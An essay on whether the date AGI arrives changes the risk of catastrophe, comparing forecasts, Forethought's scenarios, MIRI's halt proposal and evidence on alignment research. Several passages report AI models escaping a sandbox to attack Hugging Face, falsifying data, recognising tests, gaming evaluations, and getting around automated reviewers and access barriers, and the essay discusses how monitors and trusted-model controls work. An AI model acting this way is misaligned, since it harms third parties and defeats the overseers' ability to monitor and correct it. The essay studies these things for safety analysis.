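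Hadshar and Lintz's argument depends on someone being able to keep the takeoff slow once it begins. A company can bring the start forward by itself, but one commenter on their post replied that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so no company can choose a slow one. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes AI executives and researchers who increasingly believe they can't safely slow the race on their own and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. Hadshar and Lintz had hoped that companies would coordinate once the danger became clear, but company leaders now say it is clear and are still asking for a way to coordinate.

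A second commenter defended acceleration as a bet. He imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, the technology makes takeoff fast and alignment is hard, so humanity has a 1 percent chance of surviving, which falls to zero if companies accelerate. In the other, spare computing power matters a great deal and alignment is merely tricky, so acceleration raises the chance from 5 to 50 percent. Acceleration therefore raises the average chance of survival from 3 to 25 percent, but the gain comes from the jump from 5 to 50, which he assumed. He also left out a third world, in which acceleration shortens both the time to prepare and the takeoff.

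That third world is plausible, because the tools that bring AGI closer are increasingly the ones that would drive the takeoff. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, and that AI agents now handle much of the troubleshooting. People still set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Better agents would need fewer interventions, which would bring automated research closer and make it faster once it arrived. In the trade above, the early start would still lose *M* months, and *m* would be negative.

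Using up spare computing power early prevents a later buildup only if supply doesn't grow in response. Pachocki recalls that after OpenAI saw consistent gains from scaling, it sought far more computing power than it had originally planned. Hadshar and Lintz conceded in a footnote that the overhang of spare computing power might not be lower now than later if the race intensifies.

### Guessing the bottleneck

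Steven Byrnes had already criticized the reasoning behind an early start in *“Endgame safety” for AGI* (2023). He defines the endgame as the last stretch before powerful AGI, and possibly the time just after it, when people are already working with algorithms that could get irreversibly out of control. He compared bringing the endgame forward by some number of years to making every alignment researcher hibernate for that long, because they would face the same problem without the work they could have done in those years.

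A commenter replied that almost nobody holds such a crude view. Byrnes also answered a more careful version, similar to step 2, which he attributed to Kaj Sotala and Rohin Shah. It holds that an early endgame may go more slowly because there is less spare computing power. Byrnes objected that this requires guessing which obstacles capability and safety research will hit, and in what order. Sotala had counted a better understanding of neuroscience as harmful because it would shorten the endgame. Byrnes pointed out that someone who wanted an early endgame could just as well call it helpful, because it would start the endgame sooner. Whether such a discovery helps or harms safety depends on what else is still missing when it arrives.

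Byrnes guesses that computing power will not be what limits a fast takeoff. He thinks the world already has far more than AGI will need once somebody works out how to build it. If he is right, an early start avoids very little overhang. Pachocki instead sees capability rising as companies train on larger computers, with new algorithms mostly following from access to them. If computing power is the main constraint, a pause that let chips pile up could lead to a jump in capability, which strengthens the argument for an early start. The two disagree about how AGI will be built, so agreeing that a slow takeoff is desirable would not settle the question.

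Byrnes also doubts that time in the endgame is so much more valuable than time now. Researchers will know more about the real system by then, but they will be in a hurry, because if they don't deploy AGI, someone less careful probably will. Hiring ten times as many people doesn't make conceptual work go ten times faster, and if researchers find that the whole design is wrong, they may have no time to start again. OpenAI's experience so far is mixed. Reasoning models gave its researchers a new safety method, monitoring the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but Pachocki says this method is becoming less reliable as the models improve.

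One argument for an early endgame depends on the number of leading companies, not on spare computing power. A commenter on Byrnes's post supposed that AI systems will do much of the alignment research before AGI, so that safety depends on what share of automated research goes to alignment. He counted three leading companies at the time, one of them focused on safety, suggesting a share of about a third. If two more large companies and three startups caught up within two years and cared little about safety, the share would fall to about an eighth. This assumes that every company does the same amount of research, that AI systems can do useful alignment work, and that the share has to fall as the number of companies grows. A rule like the AI Futures Project's 25 percent minimum for safety research could limit the fall without bringing AGI closer.

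## The view that the arrival date matters little

People who want to delay AGI and people who want it early both care about when it arrives, but others think the date is the wrong thing to focus on, for largely unrelated reasons. Some believe the danger depends on how people spend the months around the automation of AI research, whatever the year. Others expect AI to change the world slowly even if its abilities arrive soon. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, think making it safe may take decades, so a few extra years might not help enough.

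### Only the last stretch counts

Suppose AI automates AI research in 2027 in one world and in 2035 in another, and each world then takes twelve months to reach superintelligence, with the same precautions. If only those twelve months affect the risk, the two worlds are equally dangerous. Some advocates of slowing down have made remarks that lend some support to this view. Amodei thought alignment research on the models of 2023 would have taught people very little, and Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers have the real system.

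Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) is the most detailed comparison of worlds with different arrival dates. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to superintelligence, described three scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It compared their leverage, meaning how much good a given effort would do if a given scenario came true, and did not claim that only the last stretch counts. But the scenarios show how much would have to stay the same for the date to be irrelevant.

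| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-runner | Very likely a current US company | Probably in the US, perhaps China | The US and China about equally likely |
| Takeoff | Fast, driven mostly by software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
| The world beforehand | Much like today's, with little AI outside the software industry | A decade of living with AI at today's level or better | AI deep in the economy, and 20 more years of safety work |

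Forethought concedes that people are more likely to avert an AI takeover in the 2035 and 2045 scenarios, even without any extra effort from its readers. One reason is that the most practical defenses use weaker, trusted models to restrain stronger ones, for example by monitoring them and hardening important computer systems against attack. Those defenses work less well if each new model is far ahead of the last. The last stretch is probably longer if it starts later, so even someone who cares only about that stretch has a reason to care about the date.

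It is less clear whether a deliberate delay would lengthen the takeoff. Forethought gives two reasons to expect a slower takeoff on longer timelines. First, AI can improve itself through better software, better chip designs or more chip production, and the faster of these feedback loops will probably close earlier. Second, if each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, AGI comes late and the takeoff is slow. The second reason would not apply to a law that held AGI back until 2035, because the law would not make the improvements themselves any harder.

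Forethought's other reasons for expecting lower risk don't depend on the length of the takeoff. AI safety would have more years to grow as a field, and cybersecurity, philosophy and other sciences would have eight to eighteen more years to produce something useful. Anyone who thinks only the final period counts has to deny that this earlier work would help much.

Forethought also gives a reason why an early arrival might be safer. Today's models acquire a deep understanding of human values from human writing, which may make it relatively easy to train them to act on those values. A system trained from scratch to win strategy games would probably be harder to train to do so. An early superintelligence would most likely come from today's methods, while a late one might not. Forethought still thinks it "quite likely" that the overall risk is lower on longer timelines.

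The arrival date seems to matter least for the risk that a handful of people end up controlling almost everything. Two Forethought researchers, Mia and Will, estimated the chance that fewer than 20 people would control nearly all the world's resources at some point in the next century, assuming AI itself does not take over. Mia's estimates for the three scenarios were 24, 20 and 25 percent, and Will's were about 20, 14 and 20 percent.

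Mia's working shows why her total barely moves. She considered which country might gain a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to impose its will on everyone else. For the US, the chance falls from 85 to 55 to 35 percent across the scenarios, and the chance that a coup follows falls from 22 to 10 to 7 percent. For China, the chance of gaining the advantage rises from 10 to 30 to 50 percent, and she put the chance of extreme concentration of power afterward at about half. Multiplying these out gives:

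- 2027: (0.85 × 0.22) + (0.10 × 0.5) = 0.24
- 2035: (0.55 × 0.10) + (0.30 × 0.5) = 0.21
- 2045: (0.35 × 0.07) + (0.50 × 0.5) = 0.27

The results are close to her stated figures. The danger stays about the same, but its likely source moves from Washington to Beijing, so the arrival date would still matter a good deal to anyone trying to prevent it.

Mia and Will then multiplied in their estimates for other catastrophes and for the quality of the decisions people make afterward, and both rated the future most highly if automation comes in 2035. Mia's scores were 0.21, 0.27 and 0.14, but her factors for 2045 multiply to 0.16 rather than 0.14, so the gap between her 2035 and 2045 scores should be somewhat smaller. Both researchers put little trust in the ranking and said they might have reached a different one on another day.

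On these numbers, someone trying to prevent a takeover should concentrate on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk by 30 to 50 percent more in that scenario than in the 2035 one. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start now may meet that condition. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. This doesn't mean that 2027 is as safe as 2035, and a higher risk of takeover is one of the usual arguments for concentrating on short timelines.

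### Capabilities arrive early and change the world late

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think most people who worry about timelines focus on the wrong part of the process. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades. In their account, new AI methods come first, followed by products built on them, then people's decisions to use the products, and finally changes in organizations and laws. Each stage has its own speed limit, and faster progress on methods does little to speed up the later stages.

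Safety is one of the limits on how quickly AI is adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor's example, which the AI Futures Project quoted in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis. It seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and swamped physicians with false alerts. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious, and they stay cautious when a better model comes out. AI has also been slow to replace radiologists. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton once said that people should stop training them. The Mayo Clinic has since adopted more than 250 AI models, most of them in radiology, and has 55 percent more radiologists than when he said it, according to Prospect.

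In a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so "we don't have to fret as much about the speed of capability development." They also think people can control AI without first aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". If they are right, the premises about large-scale damage and loss of control are improbable on every timeline, so the arrival date can't be their common cause.

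In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra argues that this is still a disagreement about timelines. Many people who aren't worried about extinction now expect something they call AGI within five or ten years, but she suspects they also expect a very long wait after that before AI transforms the physical world. To separate the views, she imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year.

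People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would become vastly superhuman within months and then produce centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or even days. In what Cotra calls a slow takeoff, AI also has to automate the physical side of its own production, including chips, and the world becomes unrecognizable within years. She thinks most skeptics expect research to go modestly faster or merely to avoid slowing down.

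The value of a lead in AI depends on how much AGI speeds up other research. If a six-month lead in AI means a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the country that gets AGI first could probably dominate the others. If it means six months of slightly better research, nobody needs to race and few people need to worry. Cotra adds that someone who expects a slower takeoff will probably also expect AGI to arrive later. She also notes that people with the shortest timelines tend to have a milder version of AGI in mind, so some of the apparent agreement that AGI is close comes from people using the same word for different things.

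Data from 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the economy. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, but no rise in the share of all companies surveyed that reported any effect on operating profit. Firms are adopting agents faster than they are profiting from them, roughly as the slow-diffusion account predicts. In the blog post *ai is not normal technology*, a critic accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't mean AI is a normal technology.

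Some barriers to adoption are less durable than they look, though. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence of slow diffusion, but they also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. A change in product design removed this barrier, though it would remove few of the barriers in hospitals or courts.

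Adoption figures also leave out AI companies themselves, the industry that matters most to people who fear a takeover. As Second Thoughts explained in *Lab vs. Life*, superintelligence in the scenario *AI 2027* develops in relative isolation inside a laboratory, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to come from constant exchange between research and real-world use. AI companies are the first users of their own models. They don't need a regulator's approval to use agents for AI research, and late adoption elsewhere, such as a hospital waiting ten years to buy AI, doesn't delay them.

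Agents can also cause harm before any customer installs them or any institution reorganizes around them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access, when they got out and looked online for ways to do better. The barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor describe hold back a hospital that wants to use AI responsibly, but few of them apply to an escaped agent or a criminal. They could fairly reply that OpenAI chose to run the agents with weak containment and that better containment is possible. But the attack still caused harm during development, and Narayanan and Kapoor's account places harm at deployment.

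Others dismiss the danger without relying on slow diffusion. Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who has argued that something like AGI may already exist, told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* that he puts extinction by AI in the same category as an alien landing. He thinks science fiction taught people to fear it. The arrival date matters little to him because he sees almost no risk of catastrophe.

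### A few more years are not enough

MIRI's researchers, by contrast, expect catastrophe on the present course. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt that could last decades. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Anyone who owned more than 16 top-end AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research on better algorithms, but existing AI would stay in use.

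MIRI's researchers base the length of their proposed halt on how hard they think alignment is. Developers can't yet stop their models from cheating on tasks or lying to users, and the researchers expect much harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake. Nobody knows how long those problems would take to solve, so they want an agreement that can last for decades, though leaders may later decide that less time is enough. They doubt that early AGIs could safely speed up the work by doing alignment research themselves.

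Scher and colleagues grant that a pause of about five years "might reduce risk substantially compared to the current race", but say that it might not be enough. Whether arrival in 2035 would be much safer than arrival in 2028 therefore depends on how likely alignment is to succeed in those seven years.

Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers have a 5 percent chance of solving alignment by 2028, a 20 percent chance by 2035 and a 60 percent chance by 2056, and that failure means catastrophe. Arrival in 2035 rather than 2028 then lowers the risk from 95 to 80 percent. That is a very large gain by the standards of most safety policy, but the remaining risk is still eight times the 10 percent that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. Someone with these beliefs would prefer 2035 to 2028 but oppose both. If alignment had almost no chance of success before 2035, the alignment premise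 would be about equally likely on either date, and the arrival date would have to differ by decades to change that probability much.

AI development would also have to be restrained during those seven years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued from 2028 to 2035, a system that first needed 10^24 operations would need about 5 × 10^20, far below the level at which inspectors would have to know about the training run. If advanced AI arrived late but after an unrestricted race, governments could be less able to stop its development than they are now. MIRI's researchers want a halt soon for this reason and because they doubt anyone can predict when models will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to control how people run it as well as how they train new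 ones.

MIRI admits that the agreement might not last long enough to solve alignment. A country outside it, or a secret project inside it, could build superintelligence anyway, and leaders might then have to choose between accepting that risk and abandoning the halt to build it themselves. A treaty that collapsed after ten years would have given researchers ten more years, which by MIRI's own argument might not be enough.

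### What would count against each view

If only the last stretch before advanced AI arrives matters, safety methods developed on weaker models should stop working on much stronger ones. A method that kept working from one generation to the next would show that earlier years matter too. OpenAI's growing trouble monitoring its models' written reasoning is some evidence for the view that only the last stretch matters, but one method is weak evidence, and researchers might have built a more durable one with more time.

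Narayanan and Kapoor have said that a new breakthrough in capability would not trouble them, because they expect impacts to be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly, but that recursive self-improvement might. In a 2025 footnote, they acknowledged that they are more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that their framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity of that kind, though he was not very worried about it. METR's finding that AI itself drove most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic should shift his view somewhat, although faster benchmark growth at one company is still far from a transformed economy.

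Narayanan and Kapoor also make two testable predictions, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Testing these may be difficult because they count the tools people use as part of human ability, so better AI can raise the human score too. They plan to turn their project for testing AI agents into an early-warning system for abilities that could transform the real world, and they expect such abilities to challenge their claims much more.

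The natural evidence on MIRI's position is the list of conditions under which Scher and colleagues would consider lifting the halt. They include a field of alignment research that has been solving problems for years and an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. If researchers met those conditions within five years, decades of delay would be unnecessary. But nobody can build a record that long by 2028, so anyone who applies these conditions has to reject a 2028 arrival, whatever researchers discover before then. An arrival in 2035 would at least give researchers time to try to meet the conditions.

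## Forecasts of catastrophe by the date AGI arrives

The most direct way to learn how much people think AGI's arrival date affects the risk of catastrophe is to ask them for the chance of catastrophe under each of several dates. Surveys rarely do this. They ask how likely a catastrophe is and, separately, when AGI will come, so the answers don't show how one depends on the other. In *Forecasting thread*, Eli Lifland (2022) wrote that he knew of no earlier survey that had asked how the risk varies with timelines. He posted five questions for others to answer, along with his own estimates.

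### Three ways to succeed

Lifland put the overall chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 50 percent. He divided the other 50 percent among three ways that things could go well:

- Alignment turns out not to be very hard, and common-sense safety work is enough (10 percent).
- Researchers solve alignment through hard technical work, with little help from governance and probably a lot of help from weaker AIs in aligning stronger ones (20 percent).
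- Researchers do the same hard work, but companies and governments also slow down, which leaves plenty of time with systems that are useful to study and not yet able to cause an existential catastrophe (20 percent).

If alignment is easy, the date AGI arrives hardly matters, though Lifland thought an early arrival might hurt a little. He guessed that extra time helps most when success depends on technical work, because researchers get more years and the field has longer to grow. Even then, he was unsure how much it helps, because on some assumptions a later arrival leaves less time with strong systems. The following year, Hadshar and Lintz based their case for an early start on a similar worry.

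When success depends on coordination, he didn't know whether delaying AGI helps or harms. Whoever leads the race at a later date might not care about alignment at all, which would make an agreement to slow down harder to reach. But later AGI probably comes with more warning shots, accidents that alarm people without killing everyone. He settled on delay having a slightly positive effect and concluded that timelines matter "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount".

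His estimates fell from 65 percent if AGI arrived before 2025 to 45 percent if it arrived after 2060. He also gave each period a probability, and the weighted average was 50.45 percent, close to his starting estimate of 50 percent. He called the numbers a very rough translation of his intuitions, so the even five-point steps between periods probably come from rounding.

The date matters somewhat more in his account than those steps suggest. If alignment is easy in 10 percent of cases whatever the date, the chance of success through hard work rises from 30 percent for AGI in the late 2020s to 45 percent for AGI after 2060, which is 1.5 times as high.

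### Steeper slopes from other forecasters

About 40 people, including Lifland, answered the questions in a poll attached to the thread. Of the 37 who gave estimates for both 2025 to 2030 and after 2060, 35 put the risk lower for the later arrival, most of them by more than Lifland's 15 points. The other two each put it 27 points higher.

By October 2022, Metaculus was also hosting the question, under the title *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022). The table shows the site's figures as of November 2025 beside Lifland's estimates and the poll's median answers.

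| AGI arrives | Lifland | Poll median | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 86% | 50% |
| 2025 to 2029 | 60% | 72% | 50% |
| 2030 to 2039 | 55% | 65% | 28% |
| 2040 to 2059 | 50% | 45% | 16% |
| 2060 or later (to 2099 on Metaculus) | 45% | about 33% | 15% |

Lifland's estimate drops by 20 points from the first row to the last, and the Metaculus figure drops by 35 points, more than two thirds of its starting value.

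The Metaculus figures also fall unevenly, by 22 points between the late 2020s and the 2030s, by 12 in the next step, and then by one. The midpoints of the first two periods are seven and a half years apart, so each year of later arrival lowers the figure by about three points. Lifland's figures fall by about two thirds of a point a year over the same stretch. If Amodei's extra year or two had the same effect as AGI simply arriving a year or two later, it would lower the Metaculus figures by three to six points and Lifland's by about one.

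If alignment needs decades, as Scher and colleagues believe, the risk should stay near its peak through the 2030s and fall only much later. Neither set of numbers shows this pattern.

Odds are more useful than percentages for this comparison, because a percentage that is already near 100 can hardly go up. On Metaculus, the odds of catastrophe are about 5.7 times as high for the late 2020s as for the last period. The ratio is about five for the poll medians and 1.8 for Lifland. The poll and Metaculus estimates differ a good deal on how dangerous AI is, but they roughly agree on how much the date changes the danger. Lifland's estimates depend much less on the date.

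### What a slope implies about a common cause

Forecasts of catastrophe should fall steeply with later AGI dates if short timelines make several premises of the catastrophe argument more likely, but a steep fall does not show that they do. On the Metaculus figures, catastrophe is 3.3 times as likely if AGI arrives in the late 2020s as if it arrives after 2060. An early date could produce that ratio by making a single premise 3.3 times as likely and leaving the others unchanged, in which case it would not be a common cause.

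If the date affected three premises equally instead, each would have to be about 1.5 times as likely in the early world. For Lifland's estimates, the figure is 1.1. An effect that small could mean that the date barely matters, or that it has large effects in opposite directions that mostly cancel.

In his written reasons, Lifland was somewhat confident about which way AGI's arrival date affects technical work, but he couldn't determine which way it affects coordination. His doubt about coordination is probably part of why his estimate of the risk changes only gradually with the date. He reasoned almost entirely about whether people solve alignment, and much less about what a misaligned system would do. When a reader asked whether he meant that misaligned AGI always leads to catastrophe, he said no. He thought people very likely have to solve alignment at some point, but he wasn't confident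 that the first misaligned AGI would be enough to cause a catastrophe. His estimates leave out how the date affects whether a misaligned AGI causes one.

The slope also determines how much news about timelines should change someone's estimate of the risk. Lifland's 2022 probabilities for AGI arriving in each period, combined with the Metaculus figures, give a total risk of about 22 percent. That estimate would rise to 50 percent for someone who became certain that AGI would arrive before 2030. The same news would raise Lifland's own estimate only from 50 to 60 percent. His expected dates have moved much earlier since 2022, when he gave 8 percent to AGI between 2025 and 2030, but by his 2022 figures that change alone would add no more than about ten points.

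### Late arrivals are a strange mixture

One contributor to the discussion was surprised by how high their own estimates for the later periods were, because they had been saying that people with long timelines would probably turn out fine if they were right. The contributor expected AGI much sooner than 2042, so their estimate for that date included worlds where the long-timeline forecasters were right about the technology as well as worlds where something unusual had delayed AGI. Their example was a frightening accident in 2025 followed by a 15-year ban that holds until North Korea builds AGI. That world seemed more dangerous to them than an ordinary late one, because AI would be cheaper to make by then and the takeoff would be faster.

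To estimate the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives late, a forecaster with short timelines has to imagine why it was late, and the reasons that come to mind may be alarming. Two people can agree about the effect of extra research time and still disagree about how the risk changes with the arrival date, because they imagine different reasons for the delay.

It also limits what the figures can show about a planned delay. Lifland wrote the AI 2040 scenario with five others, including Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*. Both had answered the 2022 poll. Greenblatt put the risk at 53 percent if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2030, and 30 percent if it arrived between 2040 and 2060. Kokotajlo put it at 90 and 50 percent for the same periods, and at 50 percent after 2060. Those figures average over every way in which AGI might come late, and Plan A, a slowdown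 agreed between governments, is only one of them. Plan A is close to Lifland's third kind of success, so the two can consistently expect more from it than their 2022 answers suggest.

According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo's view in 2026 is that alignment is probably solvable given enough time, but that the current trajectory will not allow enough. His median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028.

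### How far to trust the numbers

The people who answer these questions are not typical. Fifty-nine attendees of a 2026 summit on existential security gave a median 25 percent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and a median date of 2033 for a 50 percent chance of AGI. A commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that someone who expects AGI very late has less reason to become an AI safety leader. A single general outlook or social circle may lead the same people to give both early dates and high risks.

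That would make it a mistake to estimate a slope by plotting each person's risk estimate against their expected date. Lifland's format is better because it asks each person for a number for every date. It doesn't solve the problem completely, since some people answered only for the late periods and others only for the early ones. All the respondents had also chosen to take part in a forum thread about AI risk.

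Forecasts of catastrophe vary far more with the forecaster than with the date AGI arrives. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all domain experts, gave a 20 percent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the skeptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. These figures differ by a factor of more than 160, while the Metaculus forecasts for the earliest and latest arrival periods differ by a factor of a little over three. The institute asked for only one figure for the century, so its results don't show how either group thinks the arrival date affects the risk. The skeptics' forecasts by date would be especially useful, because if people who see little danger gave much higher risks for earlier dates, general pessimism couldn't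 be the reason.

Lifland's estimates may also have influenced other answers, since he posted them four minutes after the questions and almost anyone who took part could see them before answering. A discussion of an older poll, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, raised a similar concern that respondents might have anchored on the forum's debate, or given high numbers because they knew the person running the survey was worried.

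Lifland has a good record as a forecaster. A commenter in *This 25% forecast is an order of magnitude different from the Metaculus estimate of 2-2.5%* judged his accuracy on Metaculus to be comparable to that of the site's community as a whole. His forecasts were slightly less accurate than the community's at the time questions closed, but more accurate over the full time questions were open. However, such records are based on questions that have been resolved, and skill at those may carry over only partly to estimating the chance of a catastrophe after 2060.

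AGI can first arrive in only one of the periods, so at most one of the five Metaculus forecasts can be tested. No outcome can show that the slope was right, because it compares forecasts for different periods. Metaculus plans to settle the question in January 2125, when hardly any of today's forecasters will be alive to care about their scores, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to score them. A forecaster who wanted only points would therefore enter a number close to zero for every period. The figure of 50 percent for the late 2020s suggests that many forecasters are not doing this, but nobody knows how much this incentive lowers the numbers.

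The wording of these questions matters. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), a narrower Metaculus question, covers only extinction within five years, and forecasters gave it a 2 percent chance. An existential catastrophe need not involve extinction, and it may take longer than five years. On a related Metaculus question, about when the last human will die if AI causes extinction before 2300, the median answer is February 2046. That is more than 13 years after October 2032, the date Metaculus forecasters gave for the first general AI system, so a five-year limit would miss many of the cases they have in mind. The 2 percent and the 50 percent could also differ simply because people with different opinions answered the two questions.

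Forecasts may also differ because forecasters define AGI differently. A reader of Lifland's thread asked which definition he was using, and nobody replied. If AGI means the "weakly general" system that Metaculus forecasters expected in 2028, several more years could pass before anyone builds something able to take over, leaving time to prepare. If it means AI that can do all the work of the best AI researchers, the dangerous systems might follow within months. A forecaster using the weaker definition therefore has reason to give an early arrival a lower risk, and so a gentler slope, even if they agree with everyone else about the value of extra preparation.

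## Does alignment research mature with time or with better models?

People who think a later AGI is less likely to cause catastrophe are partly counting on alignment researchers to use the extra years well. Extra time helps if research advances with time, but it may advance mainly when researchers get more capable models to study. In that case, if AGI comes early, some of the alignment knowledge comes early along with the danger, and slowing the development of models also slows the research.

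### What the calendar provides

It takes years to produce experienced researchers. In 2022 the equivalent of about 300 full-time people worked on technical AI safety, and 100 on non-technical work such as policy. By 2025 the estimates were 600 and 500. The technical group grew about 26 percent a year over that period. *Field Building Analysis*, a wiki page that compiles figures from other sources, gives a growth rate of 21 percent a year since 2020.

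New models come much faster. OpenAI released its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, 2026, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days later. At those growth rates, the technical field adds about 25 to 30 people in 75 days, and most of them will need supervision for much longer than that.

Money can speed up alignment research only so far. *Field Building Analysis* puts the cost of moving one person into the field at $5,000 to $40,000, depending on the training program. Even at the top of that range, recruiting another 600 people would cost $24 million, well below the $110 to $130 million that philanthropists gave AI safety in 2024. The wiki says the main bottleneck is a talent pipeline that focuses too much on researchers, presumably at the expense of people who can manage them.

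The philanthropic total leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, including computing power. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that monitoring the model for misaligned behavior has a "significant compute cost". OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that the company gives "considerable compute" to AI agents that search for ways a model might misbehave. OpenAI gave no amount for either, so outsiders can't compare its effort with the 25 percent share for safety research that the AI Futures Project proposed.

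Published safety research has grown far faster than the workforce. By one count, AI conferences accepted more than 100 times as many safety papers in 2026 as in 2019, and safety's share of all accepted papers rose more than 25-fold. Many of the new authors are probably machine-learning researchers who took up the subject without joining a safety organization, so head counts would miss them. It is harder to say how much of this research would help with a much stronger system.

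Some work also has to happen in order, however many people are available. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had to work out what had gone wrong, then build a test that offered a similar temptation, and then run the next model through it.

Independent checking also takes time, and companies can easily cut it short. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's written reasoning on two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, about 200 times less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so in 36 of 100. Apollo still declined to treat Astra's low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence about its alignment, because Apollo had so little time and because Astra often wrote that it was being tested (in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how long it reasoned).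 Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its own alignment section to stress that finding no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable.

### What capable models provide

Several alignment methods now in use depend on abilities that earlier models lacked, which supports Amodei's case against a pause in 2023. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (September 2025) reports that researchers taught two reasoning models to consult written principles against deception before acting. A model that can't reason in words before it acts could not have used this method. The rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in the other. Rare but serious failures remained, and some of the improvement may have come from the models getting better at recognizing a test.

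The same goes for monitoring a model's written reasoning and for replaying old work sessions with a new model to see how it would have behaved. Most technical safety staff now work on empirical topics, such as aligning language models and making them harder to trick, according to the discussion of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. Extra years without stronger models would leave many of them studying systems they already know.

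Earlier work contributed more than Amodei's argument suggests, though. Companies still train chatbots on people's judgments of which answer is better, a technique that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind demonstrated in 2017 on Atari games and simulated robots. Researchers also learned from theory what to look for. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that an AI might behave well while it was weak and under observation, then stop once it was strong enough. Years passed before researchers could look for signs of test awareness in a model's written reasoning. They could not develop the tests, or many of the fixes, until the models existed.

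Time and capable models help a company only if it uses them. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI systems, measured how often models exploit flaws in a test to score well without doing the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the rate was 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9 percent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. All three companies had been through the same years and could read the same published research. The models differ in size and purpose, and good scores may partly reflect training on similar tests, but neither the passage of time nor raw capability easily explains a gap of nearly 80-fold.

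### Old failures fell and a new one rose

If better models make alignment research mature, each generation should misbehave less than the last, including in situations that nobody trained it for. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol partly tests this. Every row below except the last comes from OpenAI's own evaluations, which it ran without its usual outer safeguards. The last comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

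| Share of runs or tasks in which the model... | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| tried to get around an automated reviewer that had refused an action | 5% | 0% |
| worked around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| attacked an off-limits target during a nearly impossible hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| misbehaved seriously in replayed coding tasks from OpenAI staff | 0.135% | 0.063% |
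| completed an attack outside its assignment in AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

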